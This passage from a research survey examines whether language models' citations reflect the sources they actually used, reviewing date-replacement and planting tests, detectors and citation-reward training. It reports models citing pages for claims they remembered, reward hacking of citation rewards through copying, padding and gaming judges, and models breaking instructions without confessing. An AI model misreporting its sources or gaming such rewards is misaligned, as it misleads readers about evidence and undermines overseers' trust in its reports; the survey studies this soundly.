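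Some assistants already make such judgments. When NPR's testers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to correct a false story than when it succeeded, which suggests that better source selection would help. Users can also ask a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington, does this and says the second answer is usually better.

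When neither the page nor memory is clearly more reliable, the assistant can tell the reader that they disagree, but it has to do so early. Meta AI told NPR's testers that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. The magazine had published no such story. Meta AI did not mention that it could find no official confirmation until the sixth paragraph, after it had presented the claim as real reporting.

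## Whether a cited source is the one the model used

When a page and a model's memory agree, the model can write the same sentence and attach the same link whichever one it relied on, so checking the page against the claim doesn't show which it used. To find out, researchers have altered the pages and asked again. They found that small and medium-sized open models often cite a page for something they remembered, and that a few matching words can lead a model to cite the wrong page.

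### Supported and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of a faithful citation, in which the cited page both supports the claim and influenced it. The citation audits described earlier test only for support.

In their example, a model answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. One retrieved document says Berlin is the capital, and another says it has the best nightlife. The table adapts the example to show the four possible combinations.

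| | The cited page influenced the answer | The model answered from memory |
|---|---|---|
| **The page supports the answer** | The model reads that Berlin is the capital and cites that page | The model remembers Berlin and then cites the page that agrees |
| **The page doesn't support it** | The nightlife page makes the model more likely to write "Berlin", and the model cites it | The model remembers Berlin and cites the nightlife page because it contains the word |

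Only the top left citation is faithful. The one to its right is post-rationalised, but the reader sees the same answer and link in both cases.

Systems that look for sources only after writing an answer are designed to find support for what the model has already written. A model that reads the pages first and adds citations as it writes can cite the pages it used, but is not guaranteed to.

A researcher can use this definition to test a model in two ways. If the researcher changes the relevant fact in a page the model used, the model should change its answer or rely on different evidence. If the researcher adds irrelevant text to some other page, the citation should stay the same.

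### Replacing a date in the passages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested what happens when the fact changes. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and adds citations.
2. Software finds a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages but not in the question.
3. The software replaces that number throughout the passages, including their titles, with a false one. By default it moves a year by 18 to 40 years.
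4. The model answers the same question from the edited passages.
5. If the new answer gives the false number, the claim counts as coming from the passages. If it gives the original number, the claim counts as coming from memory. Answers with neither number are left out.

In one case, the edited passages said that Apple made the first iPhone in 1967, and a Qwen model with seven billion parameters wrote that the phone came out on "June 29, 1967". The answer is wrong, but the model did take it from the passages it cited. In another case, the edited passages gave the year 1866 for the Seljuk Empire. The same model answered from memory that the empire began in 1037, and cited two passages that no longer contained that year.

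The researchers ran 800 questions on each of six open models.

| Model | Parameters | Claims from memory | Remembered claims that carried a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1.2% | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 12 of 27 (44%) |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 8.3% | 36 of 38 (95%) |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.2% | 35 of 35 (100%) |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 13.3% | 50 of 56 (89%) |
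| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 15.7% | 66 of 70 (94%) |

Within the Qwen family, larger models relied on memory more often, presumably because they have memorized more. The trend comes mostly from the smallest and largest models, since the models with three and seven billion parameters had almost the same rate. Model family mattered at least as much as size. Llama relied on memory nearly twice as often as the Qwen model closest to it in size.

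The four models with at least three billion parameters cited 89–100% of the claims they had remembered, and 93–98% of the claims they took from the passages. A reader therefore can't assume that a claim with a citation came from the cited page. (The two smallest models often ignored the instruction to cite at all.)

### How far to trust the rates

The rates depend on how wrong the false date is. When the researchers moved dates by only two to five years, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model relied on memory for 4.6% of claims and the 14-billion-parameter model for 8.5%. When they moved dates by 120 to 200 years, the rates rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. The test partly measures good judgment, because it is sensible for a model to refuse to put an event in the wrong century. The small changes give the fairer estimate, but the researchers tested them on only two models.

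In about a quarter of its answers, the 14B model gave both the false date and the one it remembered, and objected to the source. When the passages gave 2029 as the year the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, the model reported that year but warned that the dates "seem unusually high". The test hadn't allowed for such answers, and Abbas and colleagues count them as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. These are arguably the best answers in the study, since they give the reader both the source's claim and a reason to doubt it.

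An early version of the test greatly overstated how often models answered from memory. It changed the text of each passage but not the title, so a model could still read the right year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this cut the 7B model's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%. People then judged 116 of the 14B model's answers without seeing the automatic labels, and their majority vote matched the label for 83% of the answers. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the majority thought the model had used memory, while the automatic label said it had used the passages, so the corrected rates may be slightly low.

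It is harder to say what "used" means when the model could have drawn on either the passage or its memory. The 7B model could give the right number without any passages for 220 of its claims, but it still followed the edited passage for 191 of these. With an unedited passage, either the passage or the model's memory would have been enough to produce the answer, so it isn't obvious that one of them was the real origin. The test decides by checking which one the model follows when they conflict. That is a reasonable rule, but it measures how strongly a model resists a contradicting page, and ordinary pages usually agree with what the model remembers.

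### Why checking for support doesn't reveal the origin

Repeating every question with edited pages is slow, so Abbas and colleagues looked for a faster way to detect remembered claims. They first tried entailment checkers, small models that judge whether one text implies another and that researchers often use to score citations. The main checker had an average AUROC of 0.51 across the six models, about the same as chance, and three alternative checkers did little better.

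The researchers argue that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes any test of whether the source supports the answer. This is right about ordinary searches. If a model says the Seljuk Empire was founded in 1037 and cites a page that gives that year, even a perfect checker will pass the citation, whether the model read the year there or remembered it.

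But the explanation doesn't account for the scores, because the checkers read the edited passages. A careful checker should have noticed that a passage giving the date 1866 does not support a claim giving 1037. For the 7B model, none of the passages cited for remembered claims contained the remembered number, yet the checker rated those claims as better supported than the ones the model had read. The experiment shows that these checkers overlook wrong dates. A better checker would score well on this test but still fail in ordinary use, where there is no wrong date to find.

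The most successful approach compared the model's predictions with and without the passages. In a hypothetical example, if the probability the model gives to "1037" rises only from 0.80 to 0.95 when the passages are added, the model probably remembered the year. If it rises from 0.02 to 0.95, the year probably came from the passages. The comparison takes only two passes through the model, which doesn't have to generate a new answer.

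| What the method measures | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Change in predictions for the disputed number when the passages are removed | 0.79 |
| The same change across the whole sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
| Effect of particular passages on the claim's probability | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 |

Measuring the whole sentence weakens the signal because only about one word states the disputed fact. Removing one passage at a time works poorly because the model can often get the same number from the other passages or from memory. Predictions made with the passages present were no use by themselves, because a model gives the right year a high probability once it appears in a passage, whether or not the model could have recalled it without the passage.

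The score of 0.79 also overstates the method's performance, because the researchers specified which number to examine. When they ran it on every number in the 7B model's answers, its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. More fundamentally, the method detects what the model had already learned, which may differ from what it used. Among claims the 7B model could have produced without the passages, the AUROC was only 0.65.

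### When a warning is worth giving

An assistant could use such a detector to warn readers that a cited claim may have come from memory. Let k be the cost of missing a remembered claim, relative to the cost of a false warning. If a share p of the warnings is right, the average warning avoids a cost of pk and adds a cost of 1 − p. It is worth giving when

pk > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + k)

The share p is the detector's precision. The highest precision Abbas and colleagues found was 0.45, on the 14B model. The table shows the expected results of 100 warnings at that precision.

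| k | Precision needed | Cost avoided | Cost added | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 45 | 55 | −10 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 135 | 55 | 80 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 225 | 55 | 170 |

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the warnings do more harm than good. They lowered provenance honesty on all six models because they wrongly cast doubt on more citations than they corrected. Remembered claims are hard to detect largely because they are rare, so even a decent ranking of suspicious claims will have many near the top that weren't remembered.

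If a miss is three times as bad as a false warning, the best policy reduces the total loss by 32% on the 14B model. It reduces the loss by at most 7.4% on any other model, and three models show no reduction. How many times worse a miss is than a false warning (k) depends on the reader. For someone who will open the page anyway, a miss may do almost no harm. A lawyer who needs to know whether the model relied on the current statute might put k well above 3.

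### Signals inside the model

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, looked for a better signal in the model's internal activity, which Abbas and colleagues did not test. They trained simple classifiers on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They first checked which names each model could recall. If a model knew a name, they removed it from the passage so that the model had to complete the text from memory. Otherwise, they left the name in so that the model had to read it.

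The classifiers told the two cases apart with a macro-F1 of up to 0.96. But in the training examples, the model had already learned every name it recalled and none of the names it read. A classifier could therefore do well by detecting whether a name was familiar, which is the same weakness as before. The classifiers also worked on a separate test in which a passage contradicted the model's memory, which is some evidence that they detect more than familiarity. Nobody has shown that they work when the passage and memory agree, which is when an assistant would most need them.

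Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, studied that case more directly. They compared the internal activity of nine models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, with and without a document. They treated Wikipedia text from before March 2017 as seen in training and text from after February 2018 as unseen. Their method distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95, while measures based on the text's probability stayed below 0.6. The labels are rough because the models came out several years after 2018 and may have trained on some of the later text. A model that saw a document in training could have answered from memory, but didn't necessarily do so. Yu and colleagues say their method doesn't identify the source of any particular answer.

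One can also ask the model where its answer came from. To test how models arrive at such a report, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, gave four models a one-sentence document and a question such as "What is the capital of France?", then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from their own knowledge.

The researchers changed or removed the document after the models had answered but before asking them about their source. The models' reports about their source never changed, even though they could read and quote the new document. The researchers then took the internal state left over from processing the question and answer in one run and copied it into another. The words stayed the same, but the report switched every time to match the run the state came from. The models were evidently using a trace of how they had answered rather than rereading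 the document to see whether it fitted the answer.

This makes an honest report possible. But the trace may record only that a relevant document was present. A model that reads "The capital of France is Paris" will report that it used the document, though it could surely have answered without it. The researchers also kept only the runs in which the model initially gave the expected report, so the experiment can't show how often such reports are right.

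### Moving a citation with four words

A citation can also be wrong when the right page is available and the model may well have read it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a Qwen model who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about him. Passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The researchers copied four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4 and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still there.

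This planting test comes from Wallat and colleagues, who ran it on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for answering from documents. When they took a phrase from the model's answer and added it to a relevant passage the model hadn't cited, the model cited that passage 57% of the time. The rate was 12% when they added the phrase to a random passage.

These figures have no control to show how often the model would have cited the passage with nothing planted in it. Khan and Bhuyan added one. In their main version, they plant words in a retrieved passage that the model didn't cite for the claim. Removing the words restores the original text exactly, and the model always picks its most probable next word, so it repeats its original answer, which doesn't cite the passage. The control rate is therefore zero, and the planted words cause every change in citation.

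The control matters more when the model already cites the altered passage for another sentence. If any citation of that passage counts, the planting seems to work 79–90% of the time. But without the planted words, the model cites the passage 100% of the time, because the researchers chose passages it had already cited. A study without this control could have reported the 79–90% as evidence of widespread post-rationalisation.

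The table shows how often four planted words moved the citation in the main version. The base model is Qwen2.5-7B, and the other three are search agents that other researchers trained from it.

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
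| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The base model moved about one citation in eight on the three Wikipedia sets. The rate was much lower on RAGTruth, possibly because of its web text or longer answers, so no single rate describes the model.

The search agents were no better than the model they started from. Like Search-R1, described earlier, they are trained with rewards for correct final answers (R-Search also earns credit for its search steps) and no penalty for wrong citations. The study could have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. The only difference unlikely to be due to chance was a worse result on RAGTruth, where R-Search moved 3.0 percentage points more citations than the base model.

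Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages and didn't let the agents search. This made the comparison fair, but the agents had been trained to search, so they may not have performed as well as they could. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model. Agents that choose their own pages might cite them differently.

A more charitable reading of the moved citations is that the models were following instructions. They had been told to answer only from the passages and to give exactly one citation per sentence. After the planting, the altered passage contained some of the answer's words, so citing it could count as doing what they were told. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not check the cases by hand. This reading is weak in the Ledger example, because the four words don't identify his role or the film.

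Even a clear failure here doesn't mean the answer came from memory. The model could have read about Ledger in the right article both times and attached the wrong citation number the second time. The planting test shows how a model chooses its citation, while replacing a date shows where the answer came from, so the two sets of percentages can't be added together.

### How a model decides to cite

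van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, offer an explanation for citations that follow matching words. They gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that answered the question and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied pieces of the model's internal activity from one run to the other and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket.

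The decision to cite depended on many parts of the model, starting with early layers that mark a name when it appears in both the document and the question. Later layers pass this mark along and combine it with other signals. If the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it, the activity at the answer word should have been among the strongest influences on that decision, but it wasn't. The researchers conclude that a shallow matching process, running alongside the one that produces the answer, can lead the model to cite.

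That would explain how a model can produce a fact from memory and cite a page about the same subject as readily as if the fact had come from that page. The evidence comes from one model and short questions with nearly identical documents, so a larger model writing a long answer may work differently.

The same caution applies to this whole line of research. The date replacements and the controlled planting test cover only open models with at most 14 billion parameters. The replacements work only on numbers, mostly dates. About 70% of answers to the main set of short factual questions contained a suitable number, but only 17% of longer explanations did. Both tests supply a fixed set of passages, whereas a commercial assistant can search again if the first results look wrong. The rise within the Qwen family suggests that larger models may rely on memory more often, but the largest Qwen model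 was also far more likely to express doubt about a source. A developer could run the date test on a closed commercial model by supplying the edited passages directly, since only the detector that uses less compute needs the model's probabilities.

### Whether an unfaithful citation harms the reader

Post-rationalising may help a reader who only wants to check a claim. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared systems that cite as they write with systems that add citations to a finished draft. On one set of questions, the most advanced system that cited afterwards included 75% of the reference citations, while its counterpart that cited as it wrote included 37%. Human judges found that the evidence supported every claim in 78% of answers cited afterwards and 69% of answers cited during writing. Citing while writing was more precise at verifying single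 claims but missed many more citations. Nearly all the systems used the same 8B Llama model.

The danger is that the model looks for a page that agrees with it. Let m be the chance that a remembered claim is right, a the chance that the model finds a supporting page if the claim is right, and b the chance that it finds one if the claim is wrong. When the model does find such a page, the chance that the claim is right is

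ma / [ma + (1 − m)b]

With invented values of 0.8 for m and 0.95 for a, the result depends heavily on b:

| Chance of finding support for a wrong claim (b) | Chance that a cited claim is right |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99% |
| 0.50 | 88% |
| 0.95 | 80% |

When a model answers from memory and then finds a page that agrees, the page is good evidence if few pages on the subject support false claims. The citation adds no evidence beyond the model's memory if a search can turn up support for almost any claim. This problem is most likely with outdated facts and contested questions, because old or partisan pages will support the wrong answer.

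Pages disagree often enough that it matters which one the model used. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a quarter of ordinary factual questions retrieve contradictory evidence. When GPT-5.4 Mini answered 100 questions chosen because the sources disagreed, about half of its claims were supported by one passage and contradicted by another. A standard support check would pass all of those claims. Telling the model to give a balanced answer barely changed the share of such claims.

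A faithful citation can still hide a disagreement between sources. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a very small Qwen model two documents with different answers and told it to describe any conflict before replying. It mentioned the conflict only 35% of the time. In one case, the documents dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and 1989, and the model answered 1989 without mentioning the conflict. A reader who opened the source of that answer would find the same date.

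Memory does more direct harm when it stops the model from accepting a correction. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, collected questions that models had answered wrongly from memory. They put the wrong answer back into the conversation as the assistant's earlier reply, then supplied passages containing the right one. For Nvidia's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model, a confident earlier reply cut accuracy by 16.1 percentage points compared with the same passages alone. When the user insisted on the wrong answer, accuracy fell by 32.9 points. An assistant that answers from memory and then searches for support may therefore misjudge a page that contains the right answer.

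The main risk for a reader who opens the link is missing a contradictory page that the model passed over. Reading the cited page more carefully won't reveal it, but a separate search for the opposite claim might.

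## Training models to report their sources honestly

The search agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested had learned to give right answers, but their citations were no more faithful than before. Developers who want honest citations have to reward something about the citations. Most have rewarded whether the cited text supports the claim. This is fairly easy to check, but a model can also earn the reward when it remembered the claim rather than getting it from the source. A few methods come closer to checking where a claim came from, by testing whether it depends on the cited text or by rewarding the model for admitting what it did.

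### Letting people judge the evidence

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser in which it could search, follow links and quote passages. The model then wrote an answer from the question and the quoted passages. It was first trained to imitate about 6,000 examples of people doing the task. People then compared pairs of the models' answers, and the researchers used about 16,000 of these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people will prefer.

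The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. When the references were removed, people preferred its answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

The references were partly meant to make judging easier, since checking a claim against a quotation takes much less work than researching it. But this rewards the model for picking passages that a judge will find convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge this problem and saw early signs of it in the model's tendency to accept a question's assumptions. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish would bring success, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

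DeepMind's GopherCite had to back each answer with a quotation, and software ensured that the quotation was word for word. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) had people rate whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to show it was true. The best versions met both standards on 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that needed an explanation. When the system declined the third of questions whose answers had the lowest predicted quality, the figures for the remaining questions rose to about 90% and 80%.

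GopherCite wrote its answer before its quotation. In symbols, the chance of a particular answer and quotation was

p(answer, quote | question, pages) = p(answer | question, pages) · p(quote | answer, question, pages)

The last term is the probability of choosing that quotation given the answer, so the model could answer from memory and then look for a sentence that supported the answer. Menick and colleagues did not try to prevent this. WebGPT's order is better because it collected passages before writing its answer, but it could still have chosen them to fit an answer it had memorized.

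GopherCite's reward model also received only the quotation, not the page around it. The researchers did this so that the model would evaluate what a user would see, but a quotation taken out of context could therefore score as well as a fair one.

The effect is clearest on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. People rated 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% true and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It also answered that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, quoting a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. A truthful answer about Red Bull is hard to support with a quotation, because few pages state that the drink doesn't give people wings.

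### Rewarding supported citations

Human ratings are expensive, so later researchers had software check the citations. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, used an entailment checker. Their reward has three parts:

- 0.2 for each key fact that the answer includes, and −0.2 for each one it misses
- 0.2 for each sentence that its cited passages support, and −0.2 for each other sentence
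- 0.2 for each citation that helps to support its sentence, and −0.2 for each other citation

Suppose an answer includes both key facts for a question, two of its three sentences have support, and three of its four citations help. It scores 0.4 for the facts, 0.2 for the sentences and 0.4 for the citations, or 1.0 in total.

The researchers first trained Llama-2-7B to imitate ChatGPT's cited answers. They then used reinforcement learning, attaching each part of the reward to the text it was for. For example, they placed a citation's reward on its closing bracket. This worked better than giving the whole answer one score. The final model beat ChatGPT on three sets of questions, by an average of 4.0%, 0.9% and 10.6% respectively.

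A remembered claim can earn all of these rewards if a cited passage agrees with it. The formula also rewards padding. Every extra supported sentence with one useful citation adds 0.4, even if it tells the reader nothing new. (Caps of five or ten sentences limited this in one of the two training methods.)

### How a support reward teaches copying

An obvious way to discourage padding is to reward the share of supported sentences instead of the total. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, found that models exploit this reward too, by copying. Let s_c be the share of copied sentences that the passages support, s_a the same share for sentences the model writes itself, and ρ the share of sentences that it copies. The reward is

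R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

Copied sentences nearly always have support, so their support rate, s_c, is higher than s_a, the rate for sentences the model writes itself. Suppose s_c is 0.98 and s_a is 0.90. Raising the share of copied sentences, ρ, from 0.3 to 0.8 then raises the reward from 0.924 to 0.964, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable than before.

The researchers trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. They also tried two defences, a penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour and a penalty for copying. The table counts a sentence as "empty" if it follows from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

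| Training | Reward | Words copied | Answer length | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 words | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward alone | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 words | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drifting | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 words | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 words | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

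Every version got a higher reward than the untrained model but scored lower on finding the expected answers. When the researchers penalised copying, the model mostly refused to answer.

Copying a sentence word for word from the cited page is honest about sources, because it is about the clearest case of a claim that came from that page. GopherCite used quotations for that reason. But a model that copies has mainly learned to write fewer sentences of its own, while the high score makes it seem to have learned to write reliable ones.

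Pham and colleagues propose scoring each sentence separately and giving credit only to those that the model wrote itself, that aren't empty and that the passages support. In one of their examples, an answer has one copied sentence, one empty one and one good one. GRPO made all three more likely because the answer as a whole scored well. The new method made the good sentence more likely and the other two less likely.

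The tests covered four models and five sets of questions. The median result was a 38% lower error rate in the models' own sentences and 46% more supported sentences per answer. Human annotators checked one Llama model's answers and found that the share of unsupported sentences had fallen from 33.2% to 24.8%.

The method has drawbacks. The trained models refused less often, even when the passages didn't contain the answer. The method also counts a close paraphrase of a passage as the model's own writing. And like the rewards it replaces, it gives full credit to a remembered sentence if one of the passages supports it.

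### Rewards for agents that search

An agent that searches for itself also chooses which pages the judge will see. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, designed a reward for agents that answer questions with several steps, such as one asking where the architect of a certain bridge was born. Before training, a language model splits each question into simple facts. Here they might be that the bridge opened in a given year, that a certain person designed it and that this person was born in a certain town. After each attempt, a judge model works through three checks:

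1. It looks for the name of every person, place or thing that the agent had to find.
2. It checks whether the cited pages support each fact, using only text that the agent saw during the attempt.
3. Software checks whether each supported fact connects to the final answer, directly or through other supported facts.

The share of facts that pass all three checks is the citation score, r. If the final answer is right, the agent earns

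R = 0.7 + 0.3 · r / r_max

where r_max is the highest citation score among the attempts at that question. A wrong answer earns nothing. If a right answer has a citation score of 0.4 and the best attempt has 0.8, the reward is 0.85. If 0.4 is itself the best score, the reward is 1, so an agent can earn full marks with weak evidence when all its other attempts are no better.

The larger of their two agents has 30 billion parameters. On BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find, it got 24.8% right after training with the citation reward and 18.9% after training that rewarded only right answers. On questions that every version answered correctly, the cited pages supported 6.2 of about ten facts per question before reinforcement learning, 5.3 after training on answers alone and 6.6 after training with the citation reward. So rewarding only the answer can make an agent's evidence slightly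 worse. The agent can learn to stop as soon as it has a likely answer, without checking the rest of the question.

Zhang and colleagues had to close several loopholes in the citation reward. Without the third check, agents found people and places that fitted single facts but were unrelated to the answer. The judge reads at most 20 cited pages, so an agent can't score well by citing everything it found. When wrong answers could also earn the citation reward, the smaller agent's score on BrowseComp fell from 17.5% to 13.3%.

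The judge counts only text that appeared during the attempt, so an agent can't earn credit by citing an invented page. It can still remember the architect's name, find a page that confirms it and cite that page. This may matter less here than on ordinary questions, because the training questions are deliberately obscure and the agent is less likely to remember the answer.

A judge's instructions can also reward the wrong thing. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains research agents with a citation reward of

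R = 0.6 · F1 + 0.4 · format

where F1 combines citation recall and precision. Its prompt tells the judge to call a statement fully supported if the source backs "most information" in it, and adds that the two should be "almost identical". An agent could therefore earn full marks for a statement with one invented detail. The second phrase also seems to favour the copying that Pham and colleagues found.

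*MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes two ways for a medical agent to get around a reward for faithfulness. It can search too little, which leaves it with no evidence to be faithful to, or search so much that something is bound to support its answer. To prevent both, the training method rewards a right answer only if the agent also passes a test of faithfulness. The agent loses points if it never searches, and each search carries a small penalty. That may suit medicine, but an assistant trained this way would also lose points for correctly answering a settled question without searching, even if it labelled the answer "from memory".

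*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small Qwen model on citations from published papers. The model reads a passage that cites a paper, searches for that paper and earns a reward if it picks the one the author cited. It can choose only from papers it retrieved, so it can't invent references. This is useful for finding sources, but the model learns to find a reference for a sentence that is already written, so an assistant with the same skill could become better at post-rationalisation.

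### Testing whether an answer depends on its source

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, based their reward on influence instead of support. They remove the cited sentences from the document and measure how far the probability of the model's statement falls. Then they keep only the cited sentences and measure whether the probability holds up. Let r be the statement, C the whole document and E the cited sentences. The two scores are

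drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

When they are added, the terms for the whole document cancel:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

The table shows this calculation with invented probabilities and natural logarithms. In each case the model gives the statement a probability of 0.50 when it has the whole document.

| Situation | p without the cited text | p with only the cited text | Drop | Hold | Reward |
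|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cited text is the only source | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.30 | −0.22 | 2.08 |
| The citation leaves out a sentence that the claim needs | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.30 | −1.61 | 0.69 |
| Another part of the document gives the same fact | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| The model remembers the fact | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

The reward distinguishes complete citations from incomplete ones without a human or a second model judging them. Unlike rewards based on whether the cited text supports the claim, it also gives very little to a claim the model remembered. But it gives just as little to an honest citation when the document repeats the fact, because the fact is still there after the cited passage is removed.

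A low reward doesn't teach the model to leave the citation out, either. Chuang and colleagues use the reward to choose among possible citations for a statement the model has already written. In the last row, citing nothing would score log(0.45/0.50), or −0.11, if no other part of the document mattered. Citing the sentence that agrees scores 0.11, so it still ranks higher.

The researchers started with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that could already cite sentences. For each statement in its answers, they sampled ten citations and kept the one with the highest reward. They then trained the model on about 2,000 documents to prefer the improved citations to its original ones. Training raised its citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.9, and choosing among ten citations after training raised it to 79.1. Its answers stayed about as accurate.

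Long citations are the main way to game this reward. If a model cites nearly everything, removing the cited text causes a large drop, and keeping only that text changes almost nothing. The researchers therefore excluded very long citations. They also padded some of the shorter, rejected examples with random nearby sentences, so that length alone wouldn't distinguish good citations from bad ones. On HotpotQA, training with this padding raised F1 from 64.1 to 71.5, while training without the padding lowered it to 60.5. When the researchers trained on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000, F1 fell back to 64.4 and citations were nearly twice as long.

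All these F1 scores are based on GPT-4o's judgments of whether the cited sentences supported the statements. The results therefore show that rewarding influence improves support, but not that it makes citations more faithful. Abbas and colleagues tried to detect remembered claims using versions of the drop and hold scores, but neither worked well, with average AUROCs of 0.59 and 0.67 respectively. A model trained on such a weak signal would probably learn to cite better passages well before it learned to recognise what it had remembered.

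### Naming a source without searching

Another approach is to change how the model stores facts, so that it can name the document a fact came from without searching. Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues introduced one such method, source-aware training, in 2024. The model first learns from documents that each carry an identifier, then practises answering questions and giving the identifier of the document that contains the answer. In tests with invented biographies, a small model could learn to name the right document, but it could do so for new questions only if its training also included altered copies of the documents.

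Yukun Huang and colleagues moved to real text in *CitePretrain* (2025), using Qwen models with three and seven billion parameters and document titles as identifiers. With only a title added to each document, the models could recall text word for word but could not reliably cite the source of a reworded fact. So the team generated many questions and answers about each document, some going from the source to the fact and others from the fact to the source. This raised citation precision by up to 30.2% compared with only adding titles.

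These methods could help when an assistant can't search, or when a company wants to know which of its documents an answer relies on. But they train the model to name a document that contains the fact, so they still test whether the document supports the answer. Each fact in the invented biographies has one source, so naming the right document is good evidence of where the model learned it. A famous fact on the web, like the moon's diameter, often has no single source.

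A model can also guess a source's title from the question. A model asked when Claude Shannon was born could name the Wikipedia article "Claude Shannon" even if nothing in its memory linked the date to that article. A fairer test would use facts that appear in documents with unrelated titles.

The model has to remember the identifier too, so the identifier can be wrong in the same way as a reference written from memory. An app would have to fetch the document and check it before showing the reader a link, which amounts to doing a search.

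### Rewarding a separate confession

In December 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described a way to train models to report their own misconduct. After the model answers, it is asked for a "confession", a report on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and its contents don't affect the reward for the answer.

Scoring the answer separately from the confession matters. Suppose a model cites a page it never opened and earns 1 for the answer because the answer's judge doesn't notice. It can then earn another 1 for admitting that it never opened the page.

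| | Confesses | Denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Confession doesn't affect the answer's reward | 2 | 1 |
| Confession cancels the answer's reward | 1 | 1 |

A model gains from confessing misconduct only if the confession is rewarded separately and doesn't cancel the reward for its answer. But the model then gets as much reward for cheating and confessing as for doing the work properly, so this training makes misconduct easier to find without reducing the incentive for it.

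The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 in this way. In tests designed to provoke misconduct, it broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is encouraging, but the figure depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to more than a fifth of its misconduct.

Confessions work well for false reports of searching, because the judge can check them against the record of what the model did. They are less suited to post-rationalisation, in which the model already knows the answer and then finds a page to cite for it. The record shows that the model opened the page and that the page supports the claim, so the judge cannot use it to check a confession that the model knew the answer all along. A model could then learn to write whatever the judge finds plausible. Human judging of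 WebGPT's references had the same weakness.

### A reward based on altered pages

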